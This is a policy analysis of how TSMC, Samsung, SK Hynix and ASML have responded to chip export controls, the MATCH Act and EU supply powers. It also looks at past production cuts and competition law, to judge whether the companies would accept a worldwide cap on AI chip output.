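TSMC also admits that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips and for what. This is a reason to limit production instead of buyers, though TSMC presumably didn't intend it as one, because a foundry can count the chips it makes even when it can't track where they go. But TSMC adds that foundries may be unable to verify the performance features on which some export controls depend. A cap on total computing power would have the same weakness unless inspectors could test the chips or check their designs.

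TSMC's report does not mention AI regulation under changes in government policy, where it would most naturally appear. There, TSMC describes climate law and Taiwan's new carbon fee, then states that it does not expect other policy or regulatory changes to affect its operations or finances materially. This statement cannot apply to all other government action, because TSMC acknowledges elsewhere that trade rules can affect them. But it does suggest that when TSMC wrote the report, before Amodei's essay, it did not regard laws on AI models as a serious threat to its business.

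TSMC's discussion of strategic, operational and financial risks does not mention AI escaping human control or a limit on total chip output either. TSMC does warn that attackers could use AI to write malicious code or more convincing phishing messages, and that competitors could use AI in their own operations better than it does. It also says that environmental, social and governance concerns could slow the growth of its customers' markets. Those concerns could include public alarm about AI, though TSMC does not elaborate.

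Risk sections usually list so many risks that an omission is more informative than an inclusion. TSMC's omission of an output cap is weak evidence of what its managers believe about harm to the world, because a risk section covers harm to shareholders. It is better evidence that they thought a cap was unlikely. A cap would directly restrict sales, so a company that thought one likely would have had good legal reasons to warn investors.

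TSMC also predicts in its annual report that server shipments will grow in 2026, "driven by the intensifying AI arms race". The phrase, which people who want a cap use to describe the danger, here describes a source of orders for TSMC.

### How much the companies could still undo

Of these commitments, TSMC's projects under construction would be the hardest to reverse, because it has already spent much of the money and could not easily put a chip factory to another use. SK Hynix's staged construction would be easier to reverse. Equipment usually costs far more than the building around it, so the company could leave a finished frame empty and lose only part of its planned investment. The June totals would be the easiest to abandon.

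SK Hynix's contracts would also make it harder to limit chip supply. If governments capped memory output below what the company had promised its 14 customers, someone would have to decide which customers went without and who bore the loss. Cloud companies that had paid deposits for five years of supply would have reason to resist the cap.

TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML are preparing to produce more, which will make a strict cap more expensive for them to accept, though this doesn't prove that they would refuse one. If governments limited accelerator production to its 2026 level before TSMC equipped its next factories, the company would mainly have to give up plans, but if they waited until 2028, it would have to leave finished factories partly idle while still paying for them. Each year of construction therefore raises the lowest cap that the companies could accept without shutting down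 equipment they have already bought.

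## Words and conduct under export controls

For years, governments have restricted where these four companies may sell, though they have not capped chip output. Obeying these rules is weak evidence of what limits a company would accept, but sales were at stake and the companies had time to argue before many of the rules took effect.

Most of the rules began in the United States, though none of the four companies is American. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software, technology or components. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American equipment in their factories, and ASML's EUV machines contain a light source from San Diego. A company that broke the rules could lose supplies it cannot replace, which helps explain why the companies comply.

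### ASML and the Dutch licences

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers then bought DUV machines, which were still legal.

By January 2023 the United States wanted limits on DUV machines as well, and Fortune (2023) described reports that the US had reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, where Nikon makes competing machines. The Dutch government then tightened its licensing in stages. The rules cover immersion machines, the most precise kind of DUV, which print finer lines by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

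| Date | Dutch decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Blocks ASML's first EUV sale to China |
| September 2023 | Requires a licence to export newer immersion DUV machines (the NXT:2000i and later models) |
| January 2024 | Withdraws part of a licence it had granted for two of those models |
| September 2024 | Extends the licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |

The United States had already claimed authority over some sales of the two older models, so the September 2024 decision mainly moved licensing from the US government to the Dutch government. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

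The Dutch government made the earlier decisions on supply against the wishes of ASML, the country's most valuable company, and only under pressure from an ally. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until 2024, lobbied Western governments against tight restrictions because he wanted to keep selling to China. He also complained to senior Chinese politicians about the protection of ASML's intellectual property, according to Fortune (2024). After leaving, he called the chip war an exercise in "ideology" and said officials in Washington had come to see him as a "friend" of China.

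ASML complied with each export rule and kept selling the machines it was still allowed to sell. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and probably have more than 300 in operation. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines in each of the first three quarters of 2024. ASML had no legal duty to slow those deliveries, but it could have done so voluntarily if it was worried about what the machines might be used to produce.

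The restrictions did not stop ASML from growing either. Its annual sales rose from €21.2 billion in 2022 to €32.7 billion in 2025. But ASML could replace lost Chinese orders with sales to other countries, which a worldwide cap would prevent, so its growth under the Dutch rules is weak evidence of how much a cap would hurt it.

### Fouquet's case against the controls

Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor, has been more outspoken. In September 2024 he told an investor conference in New York that the American-led campaign for export controls had become more "economically motivated" over time, and that he expected resistance to grow. He also said that the existing restrictions were slowing Chinese advances in chipmaking (Sterling, 2024, *ASML CEO*).

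His suspicion has some support. IO+ notes that the United States let Nvidia keep selling certain advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, which is hard to explain by national security alone. When Senate Democrats announced a bill to extend American equipment controls to allies, they promised to level the global playing field for American technology companies. American toolmakers would benefit if ASML had to follow the same rules.

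But the security argument can be true despite a commercial motive. Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators.

In February 2025 Fouquet put China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*. The following month he urged European policymakers to be more assertive, telling the Economist that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" and that companies that did not get enough support might leave. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, points out that leaving was never realistic for ASML, given its vast European supply chain. Fouquet had recently told Dutch television that ASML was extremely likely to stay.

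Fouquet's March 2025 appeal was about who should decide on sales limits, so taken literally it would allow a cap that European governments had freely chosen. But when he made it, a more independent Europe would probably have restricted ASML less. Four months later he asked the EU to delay much of the AI Act, a law it had chosen for itself, so his respect for European decisions may depend on what they are.

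By May 2026 he was emphasising what China would do if it lost all access. He compared the country to a person stranded in a desert without food and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated the remark from a Reuters interview. The newspaper has reasons to publicise a Western executive who thinks American policy will fail, but the quotation matches ASML's position. In November the company was still calling the proposed American law a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

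This seems to conflict with what he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2024, that China would struggle to recreate EUV machines. A country 10 to 15 years behind is not about to supply itself. The statements are consistent if he thinks the danger comes from cutting China off completely. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy older ASML machines has little reason to risk its production on unproven domestic ones, but it would have to use them if it could buy nothing else. On this view, the West should keep selling to China, but only machines that leave it several generations behind.

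That policy is coherent, and it also suits ASML best as long as the company cannot sell EUV machines to China. Fouquet's argument is about competition between countries and doesn't address what the resulting AI models might do. An executive who feared losing control of AI would have to ask whether an extra Ascend accelerator in Shenzhen was any more dangerous than an extra Nvidia one in Texas.

### TSMC, Huawei and the November 2026 rule

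TSMC's most difficult experience with export controls involved Huawei, a customer it had already dropped. In 2020 the United States barred foreign chipmakers from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers, that September.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made. By then TSMC had alerted the US authorities and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

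Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and the company may have settled since. TSMC took in about $1 billion in revenue every two days in its latest quarter. It was probably more worried about the damage to its standing with the American government than about the money.

The case illustrates TSMC's warning to shareholders that it has limited knowledge of who ends up using its chips. Under a cap, the processors would have counted against TSMC's quota whether or not they were for Huawei, provided that TSMC or an inspector recognised them as parts of accelerators.

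The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. The rule presumes that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can ship the chip freely if the government has approved the designer. Otherwise, the foundry needs acceptable evidence that the chip is not a restricted one, such as confirmation from a trusted packaging company that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator.

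On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed those alternatives for designers it has not approved. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foundry can no longer judge a chip's performance from the customer's own specifications (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

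The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and Chinese companies use them for phone, television and car chips. TSMC nevertheless reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days. *US Chip Rules Put Samsung, TSMC China Shipments Under Scrutiny* (Brooks, 2026) describes a reported pause at Samsung too. Both accounts are second-hand, so the size and length of the pauses are uncertain.

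If the reports are right, TSMC gave up sales that were probably harmless and possibly legal, because it could not quickly prove that they were. The people who design a cap could likewise presume that every large processor counts towards the quota until the manufacturer shows that it does not, which would give the manufacturer a strong reason to sort its own products. But makers of ordinary chips could have their orders held up while TSMC assembled the evidence.

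The same American rule covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, and 12 million units equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. So governments already have a legal unit for adding up the power of different chips, and a cap on total computing power would need one.

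The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Taiwan's government plans its own curbs on AI chip sales. If TSMC comments on the US rule, it could ask for a faster way to clear television chips and still accept limits on accelerators. Asking to move the burden of proof back to customers would suggest that it does not want to be responsible for what it makes.

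### Samsung and SK Hynix's plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix depend on American permission to run factories they already own in China. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps files when a device is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian.

When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it gave both companies a one-year exemption. A year later it replaced this with an open-ended permission called validated end-user status, which let them bring in approved equipment without applying for each shipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw that status at the end of the year. It intended to grant licences for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. Shortly before the deadline, it approved annual licences for 2026.

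Samsung and SK Hynix put billions of dollars into these plants before the controls existed, and they must now ask permission each year to keep them supplied. *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026) reports that both companies are also seeking to invest in more modern manufacturing processes there. That would go beyond maintaining the plants, which is the purpose for which Washington has allowed the equipment in.

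Their public response to the withdrawal was cautious. SK Hynix promised to stay in close contact with the South Korean and American governments and limit the effect on its business. South Korea's industry ministry told Washington that the stable operation of the plants mattered to global chip supply. The companies wanted to keep their own factories running and had little reason to ask for looser rules on Chinese-owned ones. Both compete with the Chinese companies CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, so restrictions on the equipment those two can buy protect Korean sales.

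Samsung and SK Hynix have a different interest in export controls from ASML's. ASML loses customers when China's memory makers cannot buy its machines, while the Korean companies gain time against a rival, CXMT. A cap that limited Korean memory but let CXMT expand would be worst for them, though they might tolerate one that also restricted CXMT.

The United States has also restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of a ban, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Like ASML, Samsung sold to Chinese buyers while the law allowed it. Demand for HBM now far exceeds supply, so the memory makers can sell to other customers and lose little revenue from a ban on Chinese buyers.

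### The MATCH Act

All these arguments came up in the 2026 debate over the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, usually called the MATCH Act. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses on 2 April. The executive branch normally sets export controls, so a president can loosen them in a trade deal. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the bill would write the equipment controls into law, making them very hard to change.

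According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would ban exports of certain "chokepoint" machines to any buyer in China and separately cut off named chipmakers. The original list of machines included immersion DUV tools and cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep, narrow holes into very cold wafers, but an amendment removed the blanket ban on the etch tools. The named chipmakers are CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Their factories would lose foreign equipment, servicing and technical support, according to the sponsors' summary.

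A pending U.S. Senate bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making countries 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not make progress, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The bill still calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". It would require officials to review the covered equipment and factories every year.

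The supporters' main concern is China's power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) opens by describing how AI and other advanced computing are transforming "military affairs and the balance of power". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it considers DUV lithography the "single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Someone can hold both views and still want the United States to build AI as fast as possible, so supporting the MATCH Act does not imply supporting a cap.

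ASML has a lot to lose from export controls because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+ reports that estimates usually put the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML might sell some of the machines elsewhere during a shortage, but its service revenue depends on access to machines already in China.

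Negotiators have softened the proposed outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China. ASML would instead need American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Washington could still decide which of ASML's existing Chinese customers get their machines serviced.

The draft exemption would cover equipment exports to existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate. This gives the Korean companies some protection, since their plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could all qualify. But Nam points out that the clause refers only to "exports". It is unclear whether ASML or Tokyo Electron could also repair and calibrate machines already there or update their software. A memory plant cannot run for long without such work, so the exemption could protect the companies much less than it first appears to.

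Congressional leaders attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the package on 3 December 2026. Faisal reported that the MATCH Act was among them and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

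Five days later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, even if the bill was delayed. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

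The Dutch cabinet says the Netherlands should decide for itself what its companies export, and Dutch members of parliament have backed this position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation. They object to American coercion more than to limits on supply. An international cap would avoid these objections if the Netherlands helped negotiate it, but not if Washington used the same 150-day threat to get Dutch consent.

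### Whether controls make China build its own industry

ASML mainly argues that the MATCH Act would defeat its own purpose, and there is evidence that China is trying hard to replace foreign equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Critics of the Act also warn that if Chinese chipmakers lose maintenance for their DUV machines, they could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them.

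Export controls can help Chinese toolmakers in a way that subsidies cannot. A new machine improves when a chipmaker uses it in production and reports what goes wrong. SMIC would not normally risk its wafers on an inferior Chinese machine if it could buy a better one from ASML, but when a ban blocks that purchase, SMIC has to use the Chinese machine and tolerate its faults while the toolmaker fixes them.

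However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The Dutch government did not block the EUV sale until 2019. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continued sales would not prevent the outcome Fouquet fears and might help bring it about.

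The controls have also delayed Chinese chipmakers. Seven years after the EUV decision, they still make their most advanced chips on older foreign machines, at higher cost and with more waste. CXMT's share of the DRAM market has nearly doubled in a year, but it has bought a good deal of foreign equipment. Its growth is at least as much evidence of gaps in the controls as it is evidence that the controls have pushed China toward self-reliance.

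The objection is therefore strongest over ten years or more and weakest over the next few. Controls probably make China try harder but achieve less for now. How much that counts against them depends on their purpose. A government that wants a permanent lead should worry about creating a competitor that no longer needs ASML, but one that wants a few years to make AI safer might accept that result, as long as it uses the years well.

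ASML's argument shouldn't be dismissed, because the company knows better than almost anyone how difficult a lithography machine is to copy. But the argument does need checking, because ASML can't sell to customers that Washington has cut off and so would have an incentive to make the same argument even if it were false.

Much of the objection would disappear under a cap that also bound China. An export control denies Chinese companies something that their American rivals can buy, so they gain by making it themselves. If Chinese factories had a quota too, and inspectors could enforce it, a domestic EUV machine would not entitle China to more accelerators. A limit that both governments had signed would also spare the companies a legal conflict. IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions could face severe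 penalties. ASML could therefore soon be unable to obey both Beijing and Washington.

Some of the incentive would remain. China might fear that the agreement would collapse and want its own machines ready in case it did. It would also have a reason to build factories before negotiations, since countries with more capacity could demand larger quotas. If the quotas preserved today's shares, China would probably see them as an export control under another name and refuse to join.

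Years of controls have also made such a cap harder to verify. While every advanced factory needs ASML's machines, inspectors can estimate a country's capacity from the company's delivery and service records. Those records would not cover factories that ran on Chinese machines. Inspectors would need records from China's toolmakers, and a state that had built up those companies to escape foreign supervision might be reluctant to give foreigners access.

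Negotiators could offer to relax the equipment controls in return for China's consent to a cap. ASML could then sell again to customers it has lost, and Chinese chipmakers would have less need for domestic machines. However, the added machines would give China more capacity to use if it ever left the agreement. Samsung and SK Hynix would have reason to object, because CXMT would be among the first buyers.

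## Government control over production volumes

Unlike export controls, an output cap would give governments control over production. No government has yet capped AI chip output, but in the summer of 2026 the industry objected to two milder plans to intervene in chip supply. However, chipmakers have made deep production cuts before, sometimes for their own profit and once at the Japanese government's request.

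### SEMI's warning about memory

*Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) is a 1 July letter to four members of President Trump's cabinet from SEMI, a trade association with more than 3,000 members across the chip supply chain. SEMI warned that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong the "demand downturn", by which it presumably meant the memory shortage, since demand was booming.

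SEMI did not name the proposal it opposed, but there are two likely candidates. In April, Senator Bernie Moreno asked the Commerce Department to make sure American carmakers were "fully supplied with memory chips", according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*. The other is NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), in which nine American trade associations, representing carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others, asked the government to ensure that memory capacity served every part of the market.

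Neither letter asked for price controls or a limit on total output. But memory makers were moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM to meet demand from AI customers. Until new factories opened, a government could have guaranteed carmakers more memory only by reversing some of that shift, which would also have limited the supply of AI memory.

SEMI argued that the market was already solving the problem. Memory makers were running their factories at full capacity, and SEMI expected them to spend $52 billion on equipment for their main type of factory in 2026, 29% more than in 2025. It forecast that memory output, measured in bits, would grow 19% a year. Producers were also using long-term contracts and setting aside supply for critical industries.

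SEMI did not explain how intervention would make the shortage worse. The usual argument is that a price ceiling makes a new factory less profitable, and that a company cannot promise a customer five years of supply if officials may give that supply to someone else. Both points are reasonable when the goal is more memory. SEMI would need a different argument against an output cap, because a cap is meant to keep supply below demand.

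SEMI supported other kinds of government help. It wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026 and consider tax breaks for people buying electronics. It also asked for faster environmental permits and trade deals to secure raw materials. But it opposed interference with companies' decisions about price and capacity, and a production cap would directly interfere with decisions about capacity.

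SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) lists Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among SEMI's members. TSMC and ASML have also been members. Two SEMI officials signed the letter to the White House, but none of the four companies covered in this report did. Because the letter was about memory, Samsung and SK Hynix had the most at stake and would probably have objected if they disagreed. Still, a letter on behalf of 3,000 companies is weak evidence of what any one of them would say about AI danger.

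The American government was pressing for more memory production. About a week after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was talking to Samsung and SK Hynix about building memory factories in the United States. Neither company had commented when 凤凰网 reported his statement. South Korea's government was backing a plan for the two companies to double their memory capacity in five years, according to SiliconANGLE.

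### Fouquet and the Chips Act 2.0

The European Union came closer to giving officials real power over chip production with two parts of the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a draft law of 3 June.

The first concerns "strategic projects", which can receive public support and faster permits. The Commission would choose the priority areas, decide which projects qualify and withdraw the status from any that stop meeting the criteria. Its top priority is a European foundry for advanced chips, including AI chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033.

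The second would apply only in a crisis, which would require a shortage bad enough to stop critical industries from getting or repairing essential products. National governments could then declare a crisis by qualified majority for up to 12 months and extend it if necessary. The Commission could require companies throughout the chip supply chain to disclose their production capacity, and could fine those that gave false figures.

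As a last resort, the Commission could also make some plants fill a particular order before all others, at a fair price. This power would cover strategic projects, other plants with a special EU status, and companies that had agreed to this in return for public money. The Commission could not demand more than a plant could make, or impose an order that would cause the plant particular hardship.

These powers would change who gets chips first but would not limit the total supply. A cap would need two of the same powers, to make companies report their capacity and to override private contracts. Under the draft, a company that broke a contract to obey the Commission would not be liable for the breach. A similar clause in a cap would protect SK Hynix if a quota stopped it from delivering memory it had promised for 2028, though its customers would bear the loss.

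Christophe Fouquet responded on LinkedIn two days after the proposal. He welcomed most of the Commission's wider technology plan, especially its efforts to increase demand for European chips. But he objected to the Commission steering and monitoring strategic projects, which he said "fundamentally need to respond to the needs of industry". Sterling reported that Fouquet wanted companies to propose the projects and the EU to avoid "over-complication and bureaucracy". Techzine's *ASML supports EU cloud plans but warns against bureaucracy* adds that some of the plan's supply-side measures worried him.

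He went further a few days later in the Financial Times interview *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, asking, "If you don't have your own supply chain, then how do you intervene?" Only about 1% of ASML's sales are in Europe, against about 80% in Asia. He argued that Europe first needs more strong chip companies, and that preferences for European products are useless if there is nothing European to buy. He also thought the Commission was too tempted to take over companies' work, such as planning data centres and chip factories.

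This criticism of the crisis powers is sensible. The EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and almost none of the most advanced ones, so an order to put European customers first could not cover the factories that matter most. By the same reasoning, ASML is an obvious place to apply a cap, because it is based in Europe and is the world's only supplier of EUV machines.

The priority orders would barely affect ASML's sales, since they would cover chips, their intermediate products and raw materials, a definition that does not obviously include lithography machines. Fouquet objected to them anyway, and he also objected to the AI Act, which would have similarly little effect on sales. He would presumably object more strongly to a limit on machine production, since he told the Financial Times that ASML planned to raise output of its newest EUV models by 50% in 2026.

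### The memory cuts of 2022 and 2023

Chipmakers can produce less when it suits them. During the pandemic, phone and computer makers stocked up on memory. When their sales weakened in 2022, they used up those stocks instead of buying more, and memory prices collapsed.

On 26 October 2022, after its operating profit fell 60% in one quarter, SK hynix (2022) announced that it would cut investment in 2023 by more than half and gradually reduce production of its less profitable memory. Its stated aim was to "normalize the market's supply and demand balance". Micron had already cut its investment plans by more than 30%, and TSMC had reduced its own for 2022, according to a report carried by Yole Group. An analyst quoted there expected SK hynix's lower investment to take about six months to affect output.

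Samsung resisted cutting output for another five months. *Samsung's chip output cut* (Kim and Hwang, 2023) reports that the company had ruled out any "forced" reduction and was using the slump to increase its market share. As the largest producer, Samsung could benefit from its rivals' restraint while still selling as much as possible.

By April 2023, memory prices had fallen about 70% in nine months, and Samsung's quarterly profit had fallen 96%. On 7 April, Samsung said it was lowering production by a "meaningful" amount. It gave no figure, but industry officials told Kim and Hwang that it would make 20% to 30% less DDR4, an older type of DRAM. Despite the fall in profit, Samsung's shares closed 4.3% higher and SK Hynix's rose 5.6% in early trading, according to *Samsung Elec Q1 profit likely plunged 96% as chip glut slashes prices* (Lee and Yang, 2023).

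Samsung's chip business still lost a record 8.9 trillion won in the first half of the year, Business Recorder reported. In July the company extended the cuts. From September it halved its NAND production, mainly by making fewer of its older designs, according to TrendForce's *After 5 Quarters of Decline, NAND Flash Contract Prices to Rebound* (2023).

The cuts appear to have worked. Samsung told analysts that its stocks of unsold memory had peaked in May and then fallen quickly, according to Asia Business Daily. Contract prices for NAND wafers began to recover in August, and TrendForce expected DRAM prices to follow. The brokerage Nomura, which TrendForce cited, reported double-digit rises in NAND prices from late August and attributed them mainly to the production cuts and to low stocks at phone makers.

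These large cuts mostly spared the chips that a safety cap would restrict. SK Hynix cut its less profitable products, while Samsung (2023) was selling more HBM and newer DRAM for generative AI. Samsung also kept investing in clean rooms and research so that it could expand later. A cap would restrict the chips customers want most, unlike these temporary cuts to products in low demand.

### Japan's production guidance

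In the 1980s a government did persuade chipmakers to reduce output. Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for DRAM, and during a slump in 1985 they sold chips at prices that drove most American producers, including Intel, out of the business. The Americans accused them of dumping, which means exporting goods below cost or below the price at home. In 1986 the two governments signed a five-year agreement to stop it.

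The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on its costs. Japan promised to prevent dumping in other countries too and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) monitored companies' costs and export prices and published supply and demand forecasts to guide how much they produced. Prices abroad stayed low, so in early 1987 MITI pressed the companies to make fewer chips.

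MITI did this through "administrative guidance", meaning requests without the force of law. Companies usually complied because they depended on the ministry in other ways. Independent brokers were harder to control, and some bought cheap chips in Japan to resell elsewhere in Asia. The United States was not satisfied, and in April 1987 it imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

DRAM prices then rose steeply, and by 1988 there was a severe shortage. Economists disagree about how much MITI was to blame, because demand for computers was also recovering and manufacturers were having trouble with a new generation of chips.

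The Japanese companies told to limit production made large profits, as did the few remaining American producers, such as Micron and Texas Instruments. Samsung, which the guidance did not cover, may have gained most in the long run. It had been losing money on memory, and the high prices helped it pay for the expansion that made it the largest DRAM producer in the early 1990s. Much of the money behind these gains came from American computer makers.

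The European Community complained that Japan was restricting exports to Europe. In 1988 a panel under the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, found that MITI's requests amounted to export restrictions even though they were not legally binding. A limit on production for both domestic and foreign buyers would probably be easier to defend, because the rule Japan broke concerns exports.

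The agreement expired in 1991. Computer makers had campaigned against its minimum prices, and the governments left those prices out of the agreement that replaced it.

### What competition law allows

SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung would have taken a serious legal risk if they had agreed with each other on their 2022 and 2023 cuts. American courts treat an agreement between competitors solely to restrict output as illegal, whatever its effects. The EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production", and South Korean law has a similar ban.

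In 2005, Samsung and Hynix, which later became SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices with their rivals between 1999 and 2002. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Hynix paid $185 million.

Companies may still reach the same decision separately. Buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron over tight DRAM supply in 2016 and 2017, using executives' public remarks about restraint as evidence. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2022, reasoning that in a market with so few producers, each could watch the others and decide independently that limiting supply was profitable.

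A sincere concern for safety would probably not excuse an agreement among the companies to cap production. In 1978 an American engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the court rejected this defence. So even if the leaders of all four companies wanted a cap, they could not arrange one among themselves without legal risk. Amodei wanted government support for limits among AI developers for the same reason.

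Governments could solve the problem by ordering the cap, but the order would have to be clear. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and limiting exports, the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to. The case lasted 16 years before an appeals court dismissed it in 2021. An informal request like MITI's would expose TSMC or Samsung to the same kind of lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might well insist on a treaty and national legislation before it cut production.

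### How a safety cap would differ

| | Memory cuts, 2022–2023 | Japanese guidance, 1986–1991 | EU priority orders (proposed) | Safety cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce stocks and stop losses | End dumping | Supply critical industries first | Slow the growth of AI computing |
| Duration | Until the market recovered | Five-year agreement | Up to 12 months, renewable | Possibly many years |
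| Verification | None, and Samsung gave few figures | Ministry monitored costs and prices | Company reports, with fines for false ones | Production records and factory inspections |
| Rivals | Each decided alone | American and Korean producers not covered | Only certain plants in the EU | Every major producer, if China joins |

The cuts in memory production suggest that chipmakers can manage the practical side of producing less. Samsung and SK Hynix reduced output substantially, kept their factories and recovered. Cutting output would cost much more now. In 2023 an extra chip often sold at a loss, so not making it saved money, whereas in 2026 SK Hynix would lose a valuable sale with every stack of HBM it did not make.

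If governments capped production, higher prices could make up for some of the memory makers' lost volume, provided that demand stayed high and governments let them keep the extra profit. Investors welcomed Samsung's production cut in 2023, and Japanese producers grew rich under MITI's guidance. ASML could not count on the same benefit, since it would lose orders for new machines.

The Japanese case also shows that cloud companies would pay for a cap. They would be in the same position as the computer makers who campaigned against the 1986 price floors, but they are far richer. They would also have good reason to call the cap a cartel. Governments could answer that charge by auctioning the quotas or taxing the chip companies' extra profit, but those companies would then have less reason to accept the cap.

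Rivals outside the agreement are the other serious problem. Samsung refused to cut production while it could take customers from companies that had, and it later profited from Japanese production restraints that did not apply to it. CXMT would have the same opportunity under a cap that left China out. If the cap covered China too, Samsung would have less to fear from complying, but inspectors would have to check far more than MITI did. Companies would have a strong reason to cheat if they could sell each extra chip at an enormous profit, whereas a company losing money on every chip will stop making them without supervision.

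## Company and government positions compared

The four companies could not lawfully arrange an output cap among themselves, so their governments would have to agree to one. Those governments want jobs and exports as much as the companies do, but they must also consider voters, allies and national security. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have each adopted or planned rules stricter than any their chip companies are known to have requested, but none of those rules limits how many chips a company may make.

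| | Binding AI safety rules | Sales to China | Limit on total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | No known position | Follows US rules | No known position; building faster than ever |
| Taiwan's government | Framework law without penalties | Plans to make unauthorised AI chip exports a crime | No known position |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Samsung made voluntary promises; no known position on Korea's AI law | Follow US rules; want to modernise their Chinese plants | No known position; expanding |
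| South Korea's government | Law with duties for developers of the largest models | Defends the companies' Chinese plants | No known position; backs doubling memory capacity |
| ASML | Asked to delay and simplify EU rules | Follows Dutch licensing; opposes wider bans | No known position; raising EUV output |
| Dutch government | Endorsed the EU AI Act in 2024 | Requires licences; opposes American coercion | No known position; wants European technology champions |

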